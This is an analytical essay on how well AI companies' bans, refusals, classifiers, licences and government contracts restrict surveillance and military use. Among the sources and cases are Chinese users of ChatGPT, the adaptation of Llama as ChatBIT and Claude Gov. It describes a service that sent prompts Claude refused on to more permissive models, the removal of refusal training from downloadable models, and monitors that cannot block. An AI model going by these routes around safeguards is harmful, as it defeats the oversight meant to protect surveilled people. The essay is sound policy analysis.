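S2T is also the most likely case of a ban interrupting surveillance. Anthropic closed the account in June 2026, while the platform was still a pilot, and found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages of its system, such as breaking into people's devices, against real targets. But the 2023 brochure shows that the company was selling surveillance before it had Claude, so the ban may have done no more than end a pilot built on one model.

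The other users in the table had already got much of what they wanted. The Yemeni cell had built simulation software that ran offline without Claude, and the Chinese military researcher could fall back on a local model. A ban takes away future help, so it affects a user who needs the model every day, such as the religious affairs office, more than one who needs a program written once.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* of February 2026 describes a refusal and, unusually, what happened before and after it. In mid-October 2025, a user tied to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and accusations of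 far-right leanings. The campaign was propaganda rather than surveillance, but the user also edited reports on monitoring and profiling dissidents.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead with five of the six original themes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) traces a hashtag from the status report to posts on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot that began in late October. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI does not think its models made them.

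The refusal didn't prevent the campaign. It is less certain whether another AI model replaced ChatGPT as the planner. The user claimed that colleagues in the province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. But the user also claimed that 300 people there worked on such operations, and some of them could presumably write a plan themselves. The campaign then failed for other reasons. Social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, according to the user, and the most-watched YouTube video that OpenAI found had four views.

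ChatGPT would not help plan the campaign, but OpenAI reports no refusal to edit an account of carrying it out. Editing the report probably looked like ordinary office work, though it was part of running the campaign. A guardrail that blocks help with planning but not with reporting makes such a campaign less convenient to run but does not restrict it.

Google had a similar experience with its Gemini model. It found a known Chinese hacking group using Gemini to compile information on particular people in Pakistan and on separatist organisations, according to The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance*. Google disabled the group's assets but acknowledged that similar targets in Pakistan appeared in the group's campaign. This suggests that losing Gemini was not a serious obstacle, though it doesn't show that the hackers used Gemini's research or turned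 to another model.

The clearest evidence of users switching models comes from biology. Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists in blocked countries covert access to Claude and automatically sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform in May 2026. The operator was back within days, then changed the software to send biology questions straight to more permissive models. The platform's customers could still reach Claude through partner companies that kept no record of prompts, which limits what account monitoring can find. None of this required a government's resources, so a security ministry could commission the same arrangement for surveillance, and its staff might never notice a refusal.

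### What exposure adds

A company's report on a banned user can inform the public about the programme behind the account, even when the ban changes little for the user. The user who tried to discredit Takaichi had uploaded reports describing more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. According to the reports, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and had forged documents from an American county court to get a social media account taken down. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the case "revealed a lot" about China's strategy (Axios, *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, 2026). OpenAI matched some of the claims to public posts, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, but could not check others, such as those about police work inside China.

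Much of this came to light because the account stayed open. If OpenAI had banned the user as soon as ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, it would not have seen the status report that showed the campaign going ahead. Leaving an account open is easier to defend when the user is only editing reports than when the user is using Claude to pick out citizens for the police to visit.

Exposure can help the people affected. Uyghurs now have reason to think that someone wants to match their travel bookings against police files. Bot Mutiny reports that the operators in the October 2026 Russian case ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian group. Those employees could learn this from OpenAI's report. Companies also pass names and technical details to governments and other companies, which can act on them without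 waiting for publication.

It is less clear that exposure makes a security service stop. OpenAI's February 2026 report described the harassment of Li Ying, a Chinese dissident who posts protest footage on X as "Teacher Li". In June OpenAI reported that another group, probably working for Chinese provincial governments, had asked ChatGPT to write insults to post at his team's account. ChatGPT refused. By September Anthropic had found that a Chinese surveillance operation was using Claude to monitor the same account.

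## Checking downloadable and state-built models

A security service that downloads a model runs it on its own computers, so it has no account for the developer to ban, and the developer's classifiers and investigators can't check its prompts or the model's answers. The developer also can't take the file back if it later learns of misuse. The only guardrails left are the model's training and its licence.

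### What survives the download

Downloadable models come trained to refuse some requests, but users who hold a model's parameters can remove that training. Attempts to make the training harder to remove have not changed this in practice. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) still listed removable guardrails among the drawbacks of open-weight models in August. The Decoder, a news site, described the safeguards as easy to bypass because no one controls access.

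A developer could try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model could provide little dangerous information even if someone removed its refusals. That might help with pathogens but not with surveillance, which only requires ordinary reading and sorting.

Who trains a model also matters, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. China's regulations compel AI providers to detect, restrict or remove content that "subverts state power", according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian government set up. Refusals trained under those rules are more likely to hinder dissidents than to hinder the officers who read their posts.

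Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Meta had few ways to enforce them once the models were public, as Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Some newer models have no such restrictions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 as open-weight with unrestricted use. An army that used one of them to pick targets would probably not be violating the developer's terms.

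### ChatBIT and Meta's exception

The best-known breach of Meta's licence is ChatBIT, a model that six Chinese researchers described in a 2024 paper. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team adapted an early version of Llama, with 13 billion parameters, to process intelligence and answer military questions, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions, but did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

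*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on measures of translation and summary quality. ChatBIT also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna failed to do. That answer is weak evidence that ChatBIT can help a commander, though its researchers thought it was ready for deployment.

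Meta's Joelle Pineau called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, that most models are trained on. The comparison is a little unfair because Meta had already paid to train Llama on about a trillion tokens, and the researchers only had to adapt it. Being able to build on that earlier training is much of the appeal of an open-weight model.

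Other Chinese groups experimented with Llama. Engineers at AVIC, a state aviation company, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and reported that it raised scores in their simulation by 25 to 31%. Researchers studied Llama for police work in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, where it might summarise incident reports and search social media posts and crime records. The papers show that the licence didn't prevent these experiments, but they provide little evidence of use in the field, because they describe research by people with an interest in reporting success.

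Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Meta dismissed the role of one outdated version of Llama as "irrelevant". Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta kept its general ban on military use, and NDTV described the new permission as an exception. Meta had more than a dozen partners ready, so it had presumably planned the announcement before the ChatBIT story was published.

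Some of the American work was close to targeting. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Scale AI was adapting Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Lockheed Martin (2024) added Llama to a tool that processes large quantities of data on its own premises, where Meta would be unable to see the prompts, just as it cannot see the PLA's.

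Lockheed Martin, a large American company that Meta could sue, had a reason to wait for the exception, while the PLA's researchers went ahead without permission. A licence's ban on military use may therefore restrict the armed forces of the developer's own country more than those of its rivals.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in military tenders

By 2025 the PLA could use good Chinese models instead. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and found references to DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from that year and to Alibaba's Qwen in one (carried by TechCentral, October 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, the Washington think tank that also published Cheung's article, counted dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools within six months. That is very few for a procurement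 platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, though classified projects may not appear there.

Much of what the PLA asked for is ordinary work for a language model. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, cite an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. More ambitious requests included a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles and a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" among its functions.

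A tender records only what a unit wanted to buy, and Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024. Most of those they reviewed had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which they take as a sign of experimentation. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and it is hard to see how anyone checked the quality of the 10,000 assessments.

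Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. Chinese military researchers also found that a DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". Others worry that the software's openness could expose code or let an enemy tamper with it.

None of this required DeepSeek's cooperation, because the PLA could have downloaded the models even if the company had objected, as it did with Llama. The US State Department accuses DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and the company did not answer Reuters' questions.

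### Police, prisons and minority languages

Chinese police forces quickly announced that they had adopted DeepSeek. Ryan and colleagues document that in February 2025 Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city and has helped police find a fugitive. The same month, police in Weiyuan County, in the poor north-western province of Gansu, announced a DeepSeek platform to "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics". Fujian's prison administration is using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments. If a county police bureau can set up such a platform, the skills required are not especially rare.

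The agencies and their suppliers have a motive to exaggerate, as Ryan and colleagues acknowledge. The Jamestown Foundation describes more modest use, with most police applications still pilots and officers mostly using DeepSeek to draft documents. However, its source for the drafting claim is a 2024 book, which can't have covered systems that police announced in 2025. It is uncertain how much these models are now used for surveillance.

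Chinese authorities have had to fund their own models for some languages. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean too poorly to be used for monitoring what people write, because few customers use those languages. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models for all four, with the goal of building a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, analyse sentiment and give early warnings. This is the clearest case of a state building models specifically for surveillance, and no American company's guardrail applies to it.

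The military and surveillance projects also share researchers. Zhang Huaping, first author of the ChatBIT paper, runs a language-processing laboratory at the Beijing Institute of Technology. He previously worked on public-opinion analysis and minority-language processing to support the crackdown in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, and now develops similar monitoring for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

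### How far behind the downloadable models are

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months in 2026, depending on the task and who measures it. In the most recent estimate, from 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills. Epoch AI's last overall comparison, in May, put the average lag since January at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months (CAISI, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier on narrow cyber tasks than on long ones.

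| Date in 2026 | Who measured | What they tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, a range of abilities | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, overall index | 4 months on average |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, narrow cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, longer simulated attacks | About 7 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
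| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6–7 months |

No row in the table measures targeting or surveillance. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to expressing the gap between open and closed models as a single number because it hides which abilities the open-weight models have. Assessments of the same model can also differ considerably. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models at cyber work.

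The lag in open-weight models matters only if the job needs something they can't yet do. Fairly weak models could translate posts and match account names to a payroll some time ago, and the "Peer Review" tool seems to have relied on a small one. A service that wants to read millions of posts may prefer a small model, since it has to pay for the computing on every post. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year. If that has held, a police office could now run something comparable to the best models of late 2025 on one good desktop computer.

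Planning an operation or running many agents at once is harder. An agent's mistake early in a long job can spoil the rest of it, which may be why AISI found a wider gap on the longer tasks. That gap and Kimi K3's poor results in the drone simulation suggest that keeping the best closed models away from a state delays its weapons engineering more than its surveillance.

War is also more competitive than most surveillance. An army may lose because its planning software is seven months behind its enemy's. A ministry looking for the teachers in its files doesn't have to beat a rival system, so it only needs a model good enough to find them.

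### Chips, data and people

The United States has tried to slow China's progress by restricting chip exports. In September 2022 it banned the export to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, two of the leading AI chips. McFaul and Bresnick, of CSET, a Georgetown research centre, argue for keeping such controls tight. Chinese companies trained many of the models the PLA is adopting on American-designed chips, so a shortage that slows the companies should also slow the PLA. Their article appeared in April 2026, when Congress was considering stricter controls, four months after the Trump administration opened a way to license exports of the newer H200.

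The PLA has also sought Nvidia's chips directly. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen H100s for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Reuters found 35 patent applications from PLA-linked academics that mentioned A100s, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's Chinese-made alternative. Nvidia replies that small quantities of old chips don't enable anything new and that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, but it has a point about quantities. Sixteen chips are far too few to train a leading model, although they are plenty for running a mid-sized one.

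Chip controls therefore do most to limit states that want to train the best models themselves. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional commission on US-China economic and security relations, argues that open release has helped Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power, because wide use leads to further improvements. The companies might have been even closer without the controls, but nobody can observe that. A service running a finished model can profile fewer people in a day when chips are short, but it can still profile any particular person.

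Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, reportedly trained their models partly on the answers of American models, a technique known as distillation. An American company might therefore slow the next downloadable model a little by detecting and banning accounts that collect answers in bulk, though it has no control over the model after its release.

States can get data more easily than most users because they already hold police files, phone records and intercepted messages. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, describes a Chinese defence institute's patent application for a military model trained on five kinds of intelligence, from satellite images to human sources. The minority-language projects are an exception, because a model needs a lot of text and these languages have relatively few speakers.

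Getting the records into one system can be harder than obtaining the model. Ryan and colleagues consider combining data across departments and localities at least as complex as collecting it. A camera may recognise a face, but someone still has to link it to a name, a case file and a patrol car. China can hire companies to do this work. Private firms have won most of the PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools that the Jamestown Foundation examined, though CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned enterprises still lead in military AI procurement overall. A government without such an industry could have the same free model but be unable to do much with it unless it bought a finished system from abroad. China already exports more AI surveillance technology than any other country.

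### The argument over open release

Meta gives both commercial and patriotic reasons for releasing its models. Clegg argued in 2024 that thousands of outside developers would improve American models and reduce their cost. He also argued that the world would settle on an open standard whether or not the United States took part, and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one.

A stronger argument for downloadable models doesn't depend on Meta's interests. If the best models were available only through a few companies, those companies would decide who could use them and could see what customers asked. Governments with influence over the companies could also decide who got access. A newspaper investigating its own government, or a small country wary of the US government, might prefer a model that nobody else can switch off or monitor. The lack of monitoring hides a secret police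 force's use of a model from Anthropic's investigators, but it also protects the force's critics.

An openly released model is more useful to whoever has more data and more power to act on the results. A teachers' union and a security ministry can both download Qwen, but the ministry also has payroll data, phone records and the police, while the union has a list of its members. Open release may reduce inequality between armies, since a small army gets software it could never have built, but it seems more likely to increase inequality between a government and the people it watches.

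Cheung concludes from ChatBIT that licences are "paper tigers" and that open release needs stronger oversight. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, doubted that anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar". His view looks more convincing now than in 2024, because downloadable models are now largely Chinese. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, a Chinese model family that is the largest on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's interface. If an American company keeps its weights private, an army or a police force can now get a capable model for reading and sorting elsewhere. The company can still withhold abilities that no downloadable model has yet, but only for the few months until one catches up.

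## What changes when a government gets its own edition

A government on good terms with an AI company can ask it for looser guardrails instead of downloading a model to avoid the public ones. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to let the CDC use Claude in a way that suited the agency's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's record contains no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

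A public model's guardrails can therefore interrupt a government's work, but the CDC got past them without having to hide its purpose or switch suppliers. Anthropic was probably right to help, since a disease-control agency has good reasons to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger. An intelligence agency can ask for the same kind of help, and the limits on its work then depend on what it negotiates with the company.

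### Claude Gov

Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's edition for national security customers, through the platforms of the company's partners. In its order of 27 August 2026, the district court described the edition's guardrails in a list of undisputed facts.

The usage policy for the Pentagon's partner platforms was much looser than the public one. As of January 2026, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. The public policy's ban on targeting software would have covered this use, but neither of the partner policy's bans would have, because a person approves each strike in Maven.

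Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping to these rules. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor in place of the public model's classifiers. It records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they could help only if someone inside the government read and acted on them.

Anthropic can't see the prompts either, so its investigators could not investigate the use of Claude Gov as they did the consultant in Mali. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

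The district court called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic is "incapable of enforcing" by technical means. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Anthropic can change the model's behaviour only by training a new one, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use. Training is therefore the only safeguard that can stop a task while someone is attempting it, and Anthropic has to do it before knowing what the task will be.

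Outsiders cannot easily tell which refusals remain in Claude Gov. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a statement of principles that it trains Claude to follow, but wrote it for its general-access models. A specialised model may follow some of these principles but not all. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit described the constitution as one of the ways Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Anthropic's chief science officer says the values it teaches Claude include respect for privacy. A military customer might reasonably wonder how much of that applies to its own edition.

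### Four contracts and a deleted ban

OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the ban. Its current policy allows national security work that OpenAI has approved, so a military can now negotiate for permission.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes Grok. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions, and their engineers and policy experts would join it in simulated crises. All four contracts also provided for repeatedly refining the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

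Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, thinks these terms cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. But the phrase "autonomous systems" is too vague to confirm that doubt, because it could refer to an armed drone or to one that delivers supplies.

The contracts show that companies can know far more about a government customer's aims than about an ordinary user's. A company that has attended briefings on military missions has a fair idea of what its customer wants. If its model then helps with targeting, the company probably agreed to the work, so a better classifier would not prevent it.

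### OpenAI's classified deployment

Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026 because the company would not accept an any-lawful-use clause without its two exceptions. OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February and published parts of it the next day. It set three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

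OpenAI says it can enforce these limits because of how it supplies the model. The model runs only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers itself. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI claims this arrangement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

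| Layer | Public Claude | Claude Gov, as of January 2026 | OpenAI's classified deployment, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals from training | Standard | Some of the same training, tailored to national security work | Safety training kept, refusals not published |
| Classifiers | Can block | Score prompts but cannot block, and Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI runs and updates them |
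| Monitoring by company staff | Staff can compare sessions and ban accounts | None | Cleared staff "in the loop" |
| Written rules | No targeting software, battlefield management or tracking without consent | Foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations allowed; mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare barred | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions |
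| What the company can do about a breach | Block the request or close the account | Rely on the contract | Change the classifiers or end the contract |

OpenAI's claim is plausible as far as enforcement goes. Anthropic had stricter written limits on those two uses but no way to notice a breach. OpenAI accepted looser limits and, if its description is accurate, has some chance of noticing when the Pentagon crosses them.

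The cloud-only rule is a weaker protection than it seems. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that much of the targeting chain runs on large cloud models anyway, and that mass surveillance involves too much data to run anywhere else. A model in a data centre could read the intelligence and rank the targets, and a drone could then attack them using its own software. The main benefit of the cloud is probably that it gives OpenAI somewhere to run its classifiers.

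Those classifiers are difficult to apply because the contract allows all lawful uses. Suppose an analyst uploads 3,000 profiles and asks which of the people know each other. A classifier might detect that most of the phone numbers are from Ohio, but it can't determine whether a court has authorised the inquiry or whether the names came up in an investigation of a foreign spy. OpenAI could block the request and risk stopping lawful work, or allow it and risk assisting domestic surveillance. Cleared staff could ask the analyst for an explanation, but would have to rely on the answer.

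It is also unclear how closely the cleared staff monitor use of the model. The February contract document that The Intercept obtained describes engineers who help government employees use the system and can work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. A section called "System Oversight" might explain who watches for breaches, but the government redacted all of it. The Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, so engineers who are there to help will see only a small part of how people use the model.

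### What the wording allows

OpenAI's summary of its red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract's wording is narrower. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no existing rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't add one. The Pentagon also writes its own policy, so it has some influence over what the clause prohibits. The clause doesn't restrict decision support.

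The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a person's approval under the same rules. The contract also cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems, but a weapon that passes those tests can still be autonomous.

OpenAI replies that the Pentagon could not loosen the contract by changing its own policies, because the agreement refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive it cites, but not for the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy". It cites the surveillance laws by the years Congress first passed them, 1947 and 1978, which doesn't settle whether future amendments would apply. The full contract may be clearer, but OpenAI has not released it.

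The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that words like "unconstrained" do not completely prohibit monitoring and leave the company's leaders room to manoeuvre. On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause saying the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon also recorded its understanding that the new clause prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from commercial brokers.

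The amended contract explicitly mentions bought data, which is a real improvement. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, had bought Americans' location data and used it to track their movements without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. That same week, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse such data at scale. She was wrong about the Pentagon's own view of its powers, so it helps that the contract addresses the practice directly.

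Critics focused on the word "intentionally". An agency that intercepts foreigners' messages also picks up messages from the Americans who write to them. US officials call this incidental collection and consider it legal. If an analyst asked the model to summarise a large set of such messages, it could produce details about thousands of Americans without anyone intending to monitor them. A former Pentagon official who worked on AI called the word a "get out of jail free card". In 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". A few months later, leaked documents showed that the NSA did so routinely.

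A word like "intentionally" is probably unavoidable. A contract that banned any contact with Americans' data would make foreign intelligence work impossible, since an American's name can turn up in almost any email. The amended clause also restricts some uses of data that has already been collected, because searching the messages for a particular American would be deliberate. But a ban on intentional surveillance would not cover a risk that Amodei had raised with the Pentagon, that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended".

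The meaning of "surveillance" is also uncertain, because the published text doesn't define it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, doubted that the Pentagon would call it surveillance if a model compiled files on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson is not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. If that commitment is binding, it excludes the agencies most likely to do this kind of work, but it does not appear in the contract language OpenAI has published. Carson did not believe it was in the contract at all, because it would keep the model out of intelligence analysis that the military needed for the war with Iran.

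Mulligan thinks the critics give too much weight to a single contract provision. She argues that American law already constrains the worst outcomes, and that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses". Glover quotes her as saying that the Pentagon told OpenAI to "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", as long as the company didn't use its usage policy to govern military decisions. Hegseth's January memo gives her account some support. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the memo's demand for models "free from usage policy constraints", which is an objection to written rules.

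If Mulligan is right, the gaps in the wording matter less, because OpenAI's model could refuse a request that the contract allows. The agreement's value would then depend heavily on how often the model refuses such requests.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) described a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that OpenAI designs for national security uses and that "have minimal refusal rates". The document, numbered P00003, was an updated version of OpenAI's contract from the previous summer. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026, which indicated that OpenAI had agreed to P00003 that day.

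OpenAI said it had never agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft and that OpenAI had rejected the wording before signing. The Pentagon said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company.

The government's handling of the document makes these denials hard to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the document was the final version, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "some stray voltage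 or wires crossing", then stopped replying.

A clerical mistake is quite possible, since several rounds of contract negotiation leave similar files behind. The signed paper from 6 February doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI could have agreed to a version of P00003 without the phrase. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but that doesn't explain why a government lawyer confirmed the document. Publishing the final contract would be the simplest way to resolve the dispute. The government did release the version for classified networks, where the section on Mission Models has the same heading but its text is redacted.

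Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. This is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". She may have meant only the talks over classified networks, which were about a later amendment. If not, the draft suggests that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals as well as looser written rules.

It is unclear from the phrase what the Pentagon wanted the model to stop refusing. Khlaaf of AI Now, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant fewer mistaken refusals, like those the CDC had encountered. A military edition has to refuse less than the public one to be very useful for targeting. When asked for help prioritising targets for drone strikes, the consumer version of ChatGPT replied that it could not provide a scheme for attacking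 "specific enemy combatants". An air force planner would need that help, and providing it would not necessarily break any of OpenAI's three red lines.

OpenAI says it has not provided the Pentagon with models that lack safety training or have their guardrails turned off. That can be true even of a model that seldom refuses, because a developer can train a model to decline a few requests and help with all the others. A useful test would give the public and military editions the same requests, some lawful and some that cross the red lines, and count the refusals for each kind. A low overall refusal rate would be reassuring if the model still refused the requests that cross the red lines.

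### Google and xAI

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in April 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes some of them. Under the agreement, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons, so it covers more of the targeting chain than the published part of OpenAI's agreement, which does not mention target selection.

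The wording of Google's contract is weaker in other respects. It uses "should not", which usually expresses a recommendation in a contract, where "shall not" would express a duty. The condition about human oversight may also apply to domestic mass surveillance, which the Pentagon could then conduct as long as people supervised it. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity. The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

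9to5Google reports that Google also agreed to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own settings and filters. A filter that can be adjusted at the government's request may still catch accidents, or misuse by a junior employee whose superiors disapprove, but it won't stop something the Pentagon's leaders have decided to do.

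Less is known about xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI accepted terms similar to Google's, as did OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the two companies do no oversight, because OpenAI's section was in its contract for classified networks, and the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's contracts for those networks.

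These differences affect real operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, said in September 2026 that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier. He told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael had written the memo that justified dropping Anthropic, so his report of users' opinions calls for some caution.

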